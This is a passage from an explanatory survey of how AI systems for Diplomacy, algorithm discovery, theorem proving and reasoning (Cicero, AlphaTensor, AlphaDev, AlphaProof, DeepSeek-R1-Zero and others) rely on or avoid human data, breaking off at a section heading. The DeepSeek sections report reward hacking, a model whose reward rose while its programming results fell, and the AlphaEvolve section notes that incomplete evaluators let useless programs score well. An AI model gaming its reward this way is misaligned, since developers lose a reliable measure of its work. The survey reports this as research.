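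The new program, Diplodocus, modeled other players using λ values that ranged from almost no imitation of human play to close imitation. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with a very low λ, so it could play better than people while still predicting that they would play like people. The researchers trained two versions, Low and High, with different ranges of λ, and tested both among other programs and then in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six anonymous humans.

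| Program | Role of human games in training | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training opponents that imitate people | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not entered | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

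The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. The scores in games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. In games between programs, starting from human games and then training freely gave little advantage over starting from scratch. Both DNVI and DORA became worse at predicting human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and still predicted them well.

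### Cicero and negotiation in English

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate privately between turns, and the language they use is itself a convention. Self-play from scratch would almost certainly not produce English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore used even more human data for Cicero, a program that sends messages as well as moving units. They had 125,261 human games, including 40,408 with conversations, which contained 12.9 million messages. They further trained a language model, pretrained on internet text, on these messages.

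An imitator of human messages might propose moves that are illegal or unwise. The researchers therefore labelled each training message with the moves that the sender and recipient seemed to be planning, and the model learned to write messages that fitted those moves. During a game, Cicero works like this:

1. It predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses its own move, using networks trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour.
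3. It selects a move for the other player that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly make.
4. The language model writes a message based on both moves, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.
5. It revises the plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

Experts rated unfiltered messages from 126 situations. When the model had only the conversation, 76% of its messages were consistent with the planned moves. The share rose to 83% when the model also had the state of the game and to 93% when it had the plan.

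Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

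## Algorithms and proofs from self-generated experience, 2022 to 2026

A Diplomacy program needs human data partly because its allies already have their own conventions. A computer can check whether a proof is correct without regard to such conventions. From 2022, DeepMind therefore applied AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to finding algorithms and proving theorems. This requires turning a mathematical task into a game with positions, moves, a reward and an exact check of the result. The check replaces the opponent, but it doesn't supply practice problems or make a first success likely. Developers have used very different amounts of human material for those two purposes.

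### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose two 2×2 matrices have entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, numbered row by row. The usual method computes each of the four entries of their product as a sum of two multiplications, for example c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, which makes 8 multiplications in all. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 7:

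m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁, m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄), m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)

m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄, m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂), m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The rest is addition and subtraction: c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₂, for instance, the two a₁b₄ terms cancel and leave a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, which is the correct entry.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. The method multiplies 7 pairs of blocks, using 7 multiplications for each pair, so it needs 49 multiplications instead of 64.

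Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, made the search for such methods into a game for one player:

- *State.* An array holds one number for every combination of an a, a b and a c. At the start, the number is 1 if the product of that a and b belongs in that c, and 0 otherwise.
- *Move.* The player chooses one multiplication by giving weights u to the a's, weights v to the b's and weights w to the c's that will receive the result. The game then subtracts u_i × v_j × w_k from each number in the array.
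- *Reward.* Each move costs 1 point, and there is a further penalty if the player runs out of moves.
- *Check.* If every number in the array is zero, the moves form a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it needs.

Strassen's m₃ is the move with u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). It removes the 1 for a₁b₂ in c₂ but turns three zeros into 1, −1 and 1, which later moves have to cancel. A good move can therefore make the position look worse by increasing the number of nonzero entries.

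The program, AlphaTensor, used a search like AlphaZero's but considered only a sample of moves, because there were more than 10¹² possible moves for most matrix sizes. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method with 47 multiplications. Applied recursively, five levels deep, to 1,024×1,024 matrices, this method takes 47⁵, or about 229 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but it reduced the number for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76.

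According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor began without any knowledge of existing algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's. The network learned from its own games and also learned to reproduce the known solutions to 5 million puzzles. Finding a few moves that clear a given array is hard, so the researchers made each puzzle in reverse, by choosing random moves and adding up the array they would clear. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than using either alone.

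The supervised half of AlphaTensor's training used no human examples. People still designed a network to suit the problem, supplied the problem's symmetries and limited the coefficients in its algorithms to a few whole numbers, such as those from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this last restriction could rule out better algorithms.

### Sorting routines that programmers adopted

DeepMind next looked for faster routines to sort short lists of numbers. Larger sorting programs run these routines repeatedly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats the search as a game in which each move adds one assembly instruction, an elementary command to the processor. The state consists of the instructions so far and their effect on a set of test lists. The reward depends on how well the lists are sorted and on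 the routine's length or measured speed.

AlphaDev found routines that sort three numbers with 17 instructions and five numbers with 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the best human-written routines. For four numbers, it matched the human-written routine's 28. An exhaustive search confirmed that 17 is the minimum for three numbers.

One of the savings comes from what the researchers call the swap move. Part of the human routine computes the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, while AlphaDev's routine computes only the smaller of A and B. This works because an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, write that the move looks like a mistake and compare it to AlphaGo's move 37.

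The researchers translated the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into the programming language C++, and the maintainers of LLVM libc++, a widely used standard library, accepted them. The routines made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. For five numbers, the team used a routine with 43 instructions because it led to better C++ than the one with 42. Another library, Abseil, adopted an AlphaDev routine for hashing, which computers use to look up stored data. That routine was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes.

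AlphaDev always started from an empty program. To test whether starting from human code helps, Mankowitz and colleagues used a different method, which makes random changes to a routine and usually keeps the improvements. This method failed to find the best routines from an empty program, but when given a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev on lists of a fixed length and used less computation. On lists of varying length, AlphaDev's routines were faster. The researchers think the random method stayed too close to the human routine, but the different goals may also explain the gap, since the random method could only aim for short routines while AlphaDev aimed for measured speed. Starting AlphaDev itself from the human routine would have been a better test, but the researchers did not try it.

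### Geometry theorems from random figures

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev could practise on the same few tasks that they were meant to solve. A program that proves theorems has to handle problems it hasn't seen, so it needs a large and varied supply. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, made one for their program, AlphaGeometry, without using any human problems:

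1. A program draws a random figure, using constructions such as the centroid of a triangle. It did this nearly a billion times.
2. A deduction engine applies rules of geometry and algebra to the figure until it can derive nothing new.
3. For each fact it has derived, the program traces back to find the proof and the smallest set of assumptions that the proof needs.
4. Some points appear in the proof although the theorem can be stated without them. The program treats these as auxiliary constructions, extra points that the prover has to think of.

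The generated data contained 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which had auxiliary constructions (extra points). A language model that started from random weights learned to write the proofs, then trained further on those with auxiliary constructions.

When AlphaGeometry gets a new problem, its deduction engine first searches for a proof. If it finds none, the language model adds a point and the engine searches again. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have sides of the same lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal.

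The researchers tested the program on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They kept the deduction engine the same and varied where the extra points came from:

| Source of extra points | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model | 15 |
| Rules written by people | 18 |
| Language model trained on the synthetic proofs | 25 |

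The earlier record was 10. Synthetic proofs clearly added more points than the hand-written rules did. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence about human data, because GPT-4 had instructions and a few examples but no training for this task.

AlphaGeometry learned without human proofs or reinforcement learning. But people wrote the engine's rules and the list of constructions. They also translated the Olympiad's geometry problems into a special language, which could express only about three-quarters of them. Because the engine used human-written rules, a geometry student could follow each step of its proofs. Algebraic methods can decide whether a geometry theorem is true by manipulating large polynomials, but they don't produce a proof that people can read.

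### AlphaProof and a million human problems

For other branches of mathematics, DeepMind used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program that treats Lean as a game. The state lists what the program may assume and what it still has to prove. Each move is a tactic, a line of text that tells Lean how to change the state. The program loses 1 point for each tactic, and the game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

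Suppose the task is to show that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One tactic assumes P and Q. Another splits the goal in two, and the prover must then prove Q and P separately. When a goal splits, AlphaProof counts only the tactics in the longest branch. If one part takes three tactics and the other takes five, the count after the split is five, not eight. This rule encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

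Human material enters at every stage of training:

| Stage | Data | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) | Publicly available code and mathematical writing |
| Supervised learning | About 300,000 proof steps | Proofs from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics |
| Translation into Lean | About 80 million formal statements | About 1 million problems, and 2,500 expert translations to start the translator |
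| Main reinforcement learning | Proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof finds | A tenth of the training data still comes from Mathlib |
| Training for one hard problem | Hundreds of thousands of variants | The problem, and a curated set of 791 examples of variants |

A prover has to be given statements to prove, whereas a Go program can reach every position by playing from an empty board. People had written far fewer statements in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean, usually several times each. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the model correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on the first attempt. Wrong translations were still useful for training because they were precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

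The main training then repeats four steps:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and asks for either a proof or a disproof. It prefers statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.
2. AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.
3. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and drops any that Lean rejects. When a goal has split, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof fails without it.
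4. If Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on its steps. AlphaProof learns nothing from failed attempts.

DeepMind used about 100,000 TPU-days to translate human problems into Lean, more than the roughly 80,000 it used to train the system to solve them.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then runs the same training loop on the variants and the original. On 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry, it solved 33% with two minutes of search on one TPU and 44% with 12 TPU-hours of search. With 500 TPU-days of this extra training per problem, it solved 58%.

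AlphaProof's final success rate was 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. The translator correctly translated only a third of the sampled combinatorics problems, compared with over three-quarters of those in the other two subjects. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with few sound combinatorics problems to practise on, although combinatorics proofs may simply be harder to write in Lean.

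#### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 Olympiad, and experts translated the five problems outside geometry into formal language by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but just 7% of those to the sixth, which only five contestants had solved. It then proved the right answers to all three problems after two to three days of extra training on each.

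A successor to AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, and both combinatorics problems went unsolved. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the official rules and gave them full points. The total was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human contestants have hours rather than days, and they have to understand the questions themselves.

AlphaProof became far stronger than the network that had only imitated human proofs, so most of its skill came from its own attempts. But Hubert and colleagues don't report a run without the human text or the Mathlib proofs. A network with random weights would mostly produce text that Lean can't parse, and might never finish a proof to learn from, whereas even random play in Go ends with a winner.

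### AlphaEvolve's language model and evaluator

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on human text in another way, because its ideas come from a general language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a collection of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. The language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them are used in the next round. This process improves the programs but does not change the language model's weights.

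The user normally supplies the evaluator, along with a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. A good evaluator can be hard to write. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. If the evaluator leaves out a condition that the expert takes for granted, a useless program can score well.

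*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) also returns to Strassen's problem and reports a method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method uses 47 but works only modulo 2, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

### The Jacobian counterexample

By 2026, mathematicians were getting major results from language models not built specifically for mathematics. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had used the company's language model Fable 5, according to *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* in Monash Lens. In the announcement, he credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

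The conjecture is about maps that take several numbers and compute the same number of new ones using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it isn't zero, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output. The counterexample is

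F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The counterexample's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it maps the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in the proof language Isabelle on the day of the announcement, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Checks in Lean appeared the same day.

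The result was quick to verify, but the formula doesn't show why it works. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calculates that the determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which cancel. Each of the map's three polynomials can have at most 120 coefficients, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

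Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao worked through for himself. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three different pairs give the same cubic, just as three points give the same output in the counterexample. But if L and Q share no root, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to L. Multiplication can then be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

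The remaining step is to show that the allowed pairs form ordinary three-dimensional space. A pair has five coefficients, and Tao imposes two conditions on them, one of which keeps the roots of L and Q apart. He proves by calculation that the pairs satisfying both conditions match three-dimensional space exactly, but admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

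*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula but leaves its coefficients as an open question. Tao's construction goes further and produces the coefficients, up to a simple change of variables. People had to work out both explanations after they already knew the answer was right.

Fable is a large language model, so its training began with human-written text, which must have included a lot of algebra and perhaps earlier work on this conjecture. Tao describes the mathematics but not the training, and companies generally publish far less about the data behind such models than DeepMind did for AlphaProof. The counterexample shows that a system trained on human text can find something people had missed, but not what the same system would have done without that text.

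## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement learning without worked solutions, 2025

AlphaProof learned from human proofs before it learned from its own attempts. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that solves problems in ordinary text. It skipped the equivalent stage and went straight from predicting text to learning from its own answers. DeepSeek then used some worked examples to train a second model, DeepSeek-R1.

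### The stage that DeepSeek skipped

Developers usually train a reasoning model in three stages. The first is pretraining, which produces a base model. The second is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the base model to reproduce good answers to questions, written by people or by another model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

DeepSeek had used all three stages for an earlier model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers.

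In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say they dropped the middle stage because they suspected that copying human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They add in the supplement that human answers often leave out reflection and checking. A textbook solution, for example, usually gives only the steps that worked, so a model that copies it gets no practice in noticing a mistake and trying something else.

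Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked solutions in between, is known as zero RL.

### Questions and rewards

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. DeepSeek put each training question into the same short template, which describes an assistant that reasons about a question and then answers it, with markers separating the reasoning from the answer. According to the first preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers deliberately left out advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to reflect.

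The supplement lists 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The developers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. People had written most of the questions and supplied the correct answers, so the training still used human input.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 if it didn't. For programming tasks, it depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning, so a muddled argument that reached the right answer received the same reward as a clear one.

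DeepSeek did not use a reward model for R1-Zero because of reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. Guo and colleagues had seen this when they trained with a reward model for helpfulness. The trained model's reward kept rising while its results on programming problems got worse. They also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether it was correct.

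The developers also tried a method closer to AlphaZero's, without success. They split answers into parts and used a value network to guide a search through possible continuations. But text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. Limiting the search could leave the model stuck on poor solutions, and the value network was hard to train. R1-Zero therefore learned without search, as AlphaStar had, and received its main reward only at the end of each answer.

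### Learning from 16 answers to one question

DeepSeek replaced the value network with a simple comparison. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A_i is called the advantage. Michie's revised noughts-and-crosses program also compared each result with an average, but it averaged the results of past games.

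R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. Suppose four are correct and all 16 have the right format, so the format reward makes no difference. The average accuracy reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the four correct answers more likely and the other 12 less likely.

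If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the accuracy reward, so the base model has to succeed sometimes. At the start of training, it solved 15.6% of the problems on one difficult mathematics test. For a question with that chance of success, at least one of 16 attempts will be correct about 93% of the time.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

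J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_{i=1}^{G} ( min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ) ]

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log [π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q)] − 1

G is the number of answers in the group, and E averages over questions and groups. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer o_i to question q under the current model, π_θ, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, π_old. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which prevents one group of answers from changing the model too much. With ε = 0.2, for example, once a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as it was under π_old, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective.

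D_i estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a reference version, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. AlphaStar and Diplodocus were similarly penalized for departing from a fixed policy trained on human games. R1-Zero's β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's changes, but it did not keep the model close to the original version, which had been trained on human text.

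GRPO mainly saves computation. The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a value network about as large as the language model. This network must predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult if the model may later retract what it has written. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, with its usual settings PPO did much worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning.

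### Results of the main run

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. This took 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

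The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the first preprint gave a final score of 71.0%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%.

The table compares R1-Zero with R1 and with DeepSeek-V3, a general assistant that DeepSeek made from the same base model with the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

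| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO) 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero beat V3 on all four tests, but V3 was not trained to write long reasoning before its answers. The gap therefore shows what this kind of reinforcement learning can add, but does not isolate the effect of omitting worked solutions. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, because the developers removed pretraining text that overlapped with test questions, although they admit that paraphrases could have remained. The Chinese olympiad, where R1-Zero did best, also took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024.

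R1-Zero and R1 also scored similarly in an outside test. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to require adapting to new problems. R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle and R1 used about 6,000.

Most of R1-Zero's improvement came on hard problems. On the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, its accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, R1-Zero solved 98% of the easy problems but only 17% of the hard ones, compared with 34% for R1.

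### Why the answers grew longer

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues see this as the model learning to spend more time on reasoning. The developers also contributed to the growth by doubling the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both the average length and the accuracy jumped.

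Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose that GRPO may be partly responsible for the growth in answer length. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is therefore penalized 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Training favors short answers among the correct ones but penalizes long answers less among the wrong ones, so wrong answers can keep getting longer without getting better.

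Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For example, if only one of 16 answers is correct, that answer's advantage is +3.87. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and accuracy did not fall.

This shows that longer answers don't always mean better reasoning. It is less clear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in the *Nature* paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, and R1-Zero's accuracy on hard problems rose as its answers got longer.

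### The "aha moment"

In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and got an equation containing x⁴. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

The first preprint presents this as the model learning to reconsider its first approach, and calls it an "aha moment" for the researchers as well. But the second attempt also begins by squaring both sides, and the printed excerpt stops before the answer, so it shows the model starting over but doesn't show it finding a better solution.

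Guo and colleagues later tracked ten words, chosen by three experts, that can signal reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". These words became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after about step 8,000. The researchers infer that different forms of reflection developed at different stages.

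The counts are hard to interpret because the answers were also getting longer, and longer text will contain more uses of "but" and "however". The late rise of "wait" also happened near step 8,200, when the developers raised the length limit. A count per thousand tokens would have helped separate reflection from length. Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero themselves on problems from MATH and found that answers containing self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

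During peer review, DeepSeek toned down language that described the model in human terms, *Scientific American* reports. The *Nature* version still kept the phrase "aha moment".

### What R1 added back

R1-Zero was good at problems with checkable answers but much less useful as a general assistant. Its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

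1. *Cold-start examples.* The developers collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model used these as a guide for rewriting others, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to reproduce them. DeepSeek calls the resulting model Dev1.
2. *Reinforcement learning on reasoning.* This used R1-Zero's rewards plus one for keeping to a single language, and produced Dev2.
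3. *About 800,000 supervised samples.* Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions generated by the model from stage 2, nearly all in mathematics and programming. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and partly came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The developers trained the base model again on the whole set to make Dev3.
4. *Reinforcement learning with preference rewards.* For reasoning problems, the rewards still came from fixed checks. For general requests, they came from reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking.

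The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 judgements in which DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, not from direct records of what people liked.

The extra stages took about 46,000 GPU-hours, which brought the total for both models to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. They affected different abilities:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
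| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |

On IF-Eval, R1-Zero scored below its base model, which had 58.6%. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems had apparently made the model worse at following instructions. A few thousand examples were enough to raise the score above the base model's. The largest gains on general requests came in the final stage, when the developers added the preference rewards.

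Some of that last gain may reflect how the benchmarks are judged. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the judgements for its reward model. Human votes are better evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between anonymous answers.

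The cold-start examples also made the reasoning sound more human. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users found it more engaging. The developers warn that it may lead people to trust the model too much, and that R1's lively reasoning mostly reflects their design choices, not human-like intelligence.

### Did worked solutions hold the model back?

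The best available comparison is between R1-Zero and Dev2, which learned from worked examples before its reinforcement learning. R1-Zero scored higher on AIME (77.9% to 74.0%) and the Chinese olympiad (88.1% to 73.9%), while Dev2 had a higher Codeforces rating (1,687 to 1,444). But Dev2 was also trained with the language reward and, late in training, a lower limit on answer length. More importantly, its worked examples were edited versions of R1-Zero's solutions. DeepSeek did not report training the same base model on ordinary human solutions and then giving it the same reinforcement learning, so its original reason for skipping those solutions remains plausible but untested.

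Worked solutions from a stronger model helped smaller models. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. Another copy, trained only to reproduce the 800,000 samples collected for R1, reached 72.6%. DeepSeek's early attempts at zero RL with models of 7 and 16 billion weights had failed, as their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Size was not the only factor, since a later run with a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version.

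## How much R1-Zero owed to human text

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions after pretraining, but Guo and colleagues write that the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text contained a large amount of step-by-step reasoning. They say this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The developers say they did not include these answers deliberately, but they accept that the base model may have learned indirectly from other powerful models. Companies usually fine-tune those models on good answers, so R1-Zero may have benefited from that fine-tuning even though DeepSeek skipped the stage when training R1-Zero itself.

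AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. A language model that started that way would almost never earn a reward, whereas R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems.

DeepSeek tested whether zero RL depends on text leaked from reasoning models. It applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, the first reasoning model. The base model's training data therefore could not have included solutions copied from reasoning models. After zero RL, the model scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for the conventionally trained version, so the method can evidently work without such text. But web pages from before August 2024 still contain plenty of solutions written by people and answers from ordinary language models.

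### Self-reflection in the base model

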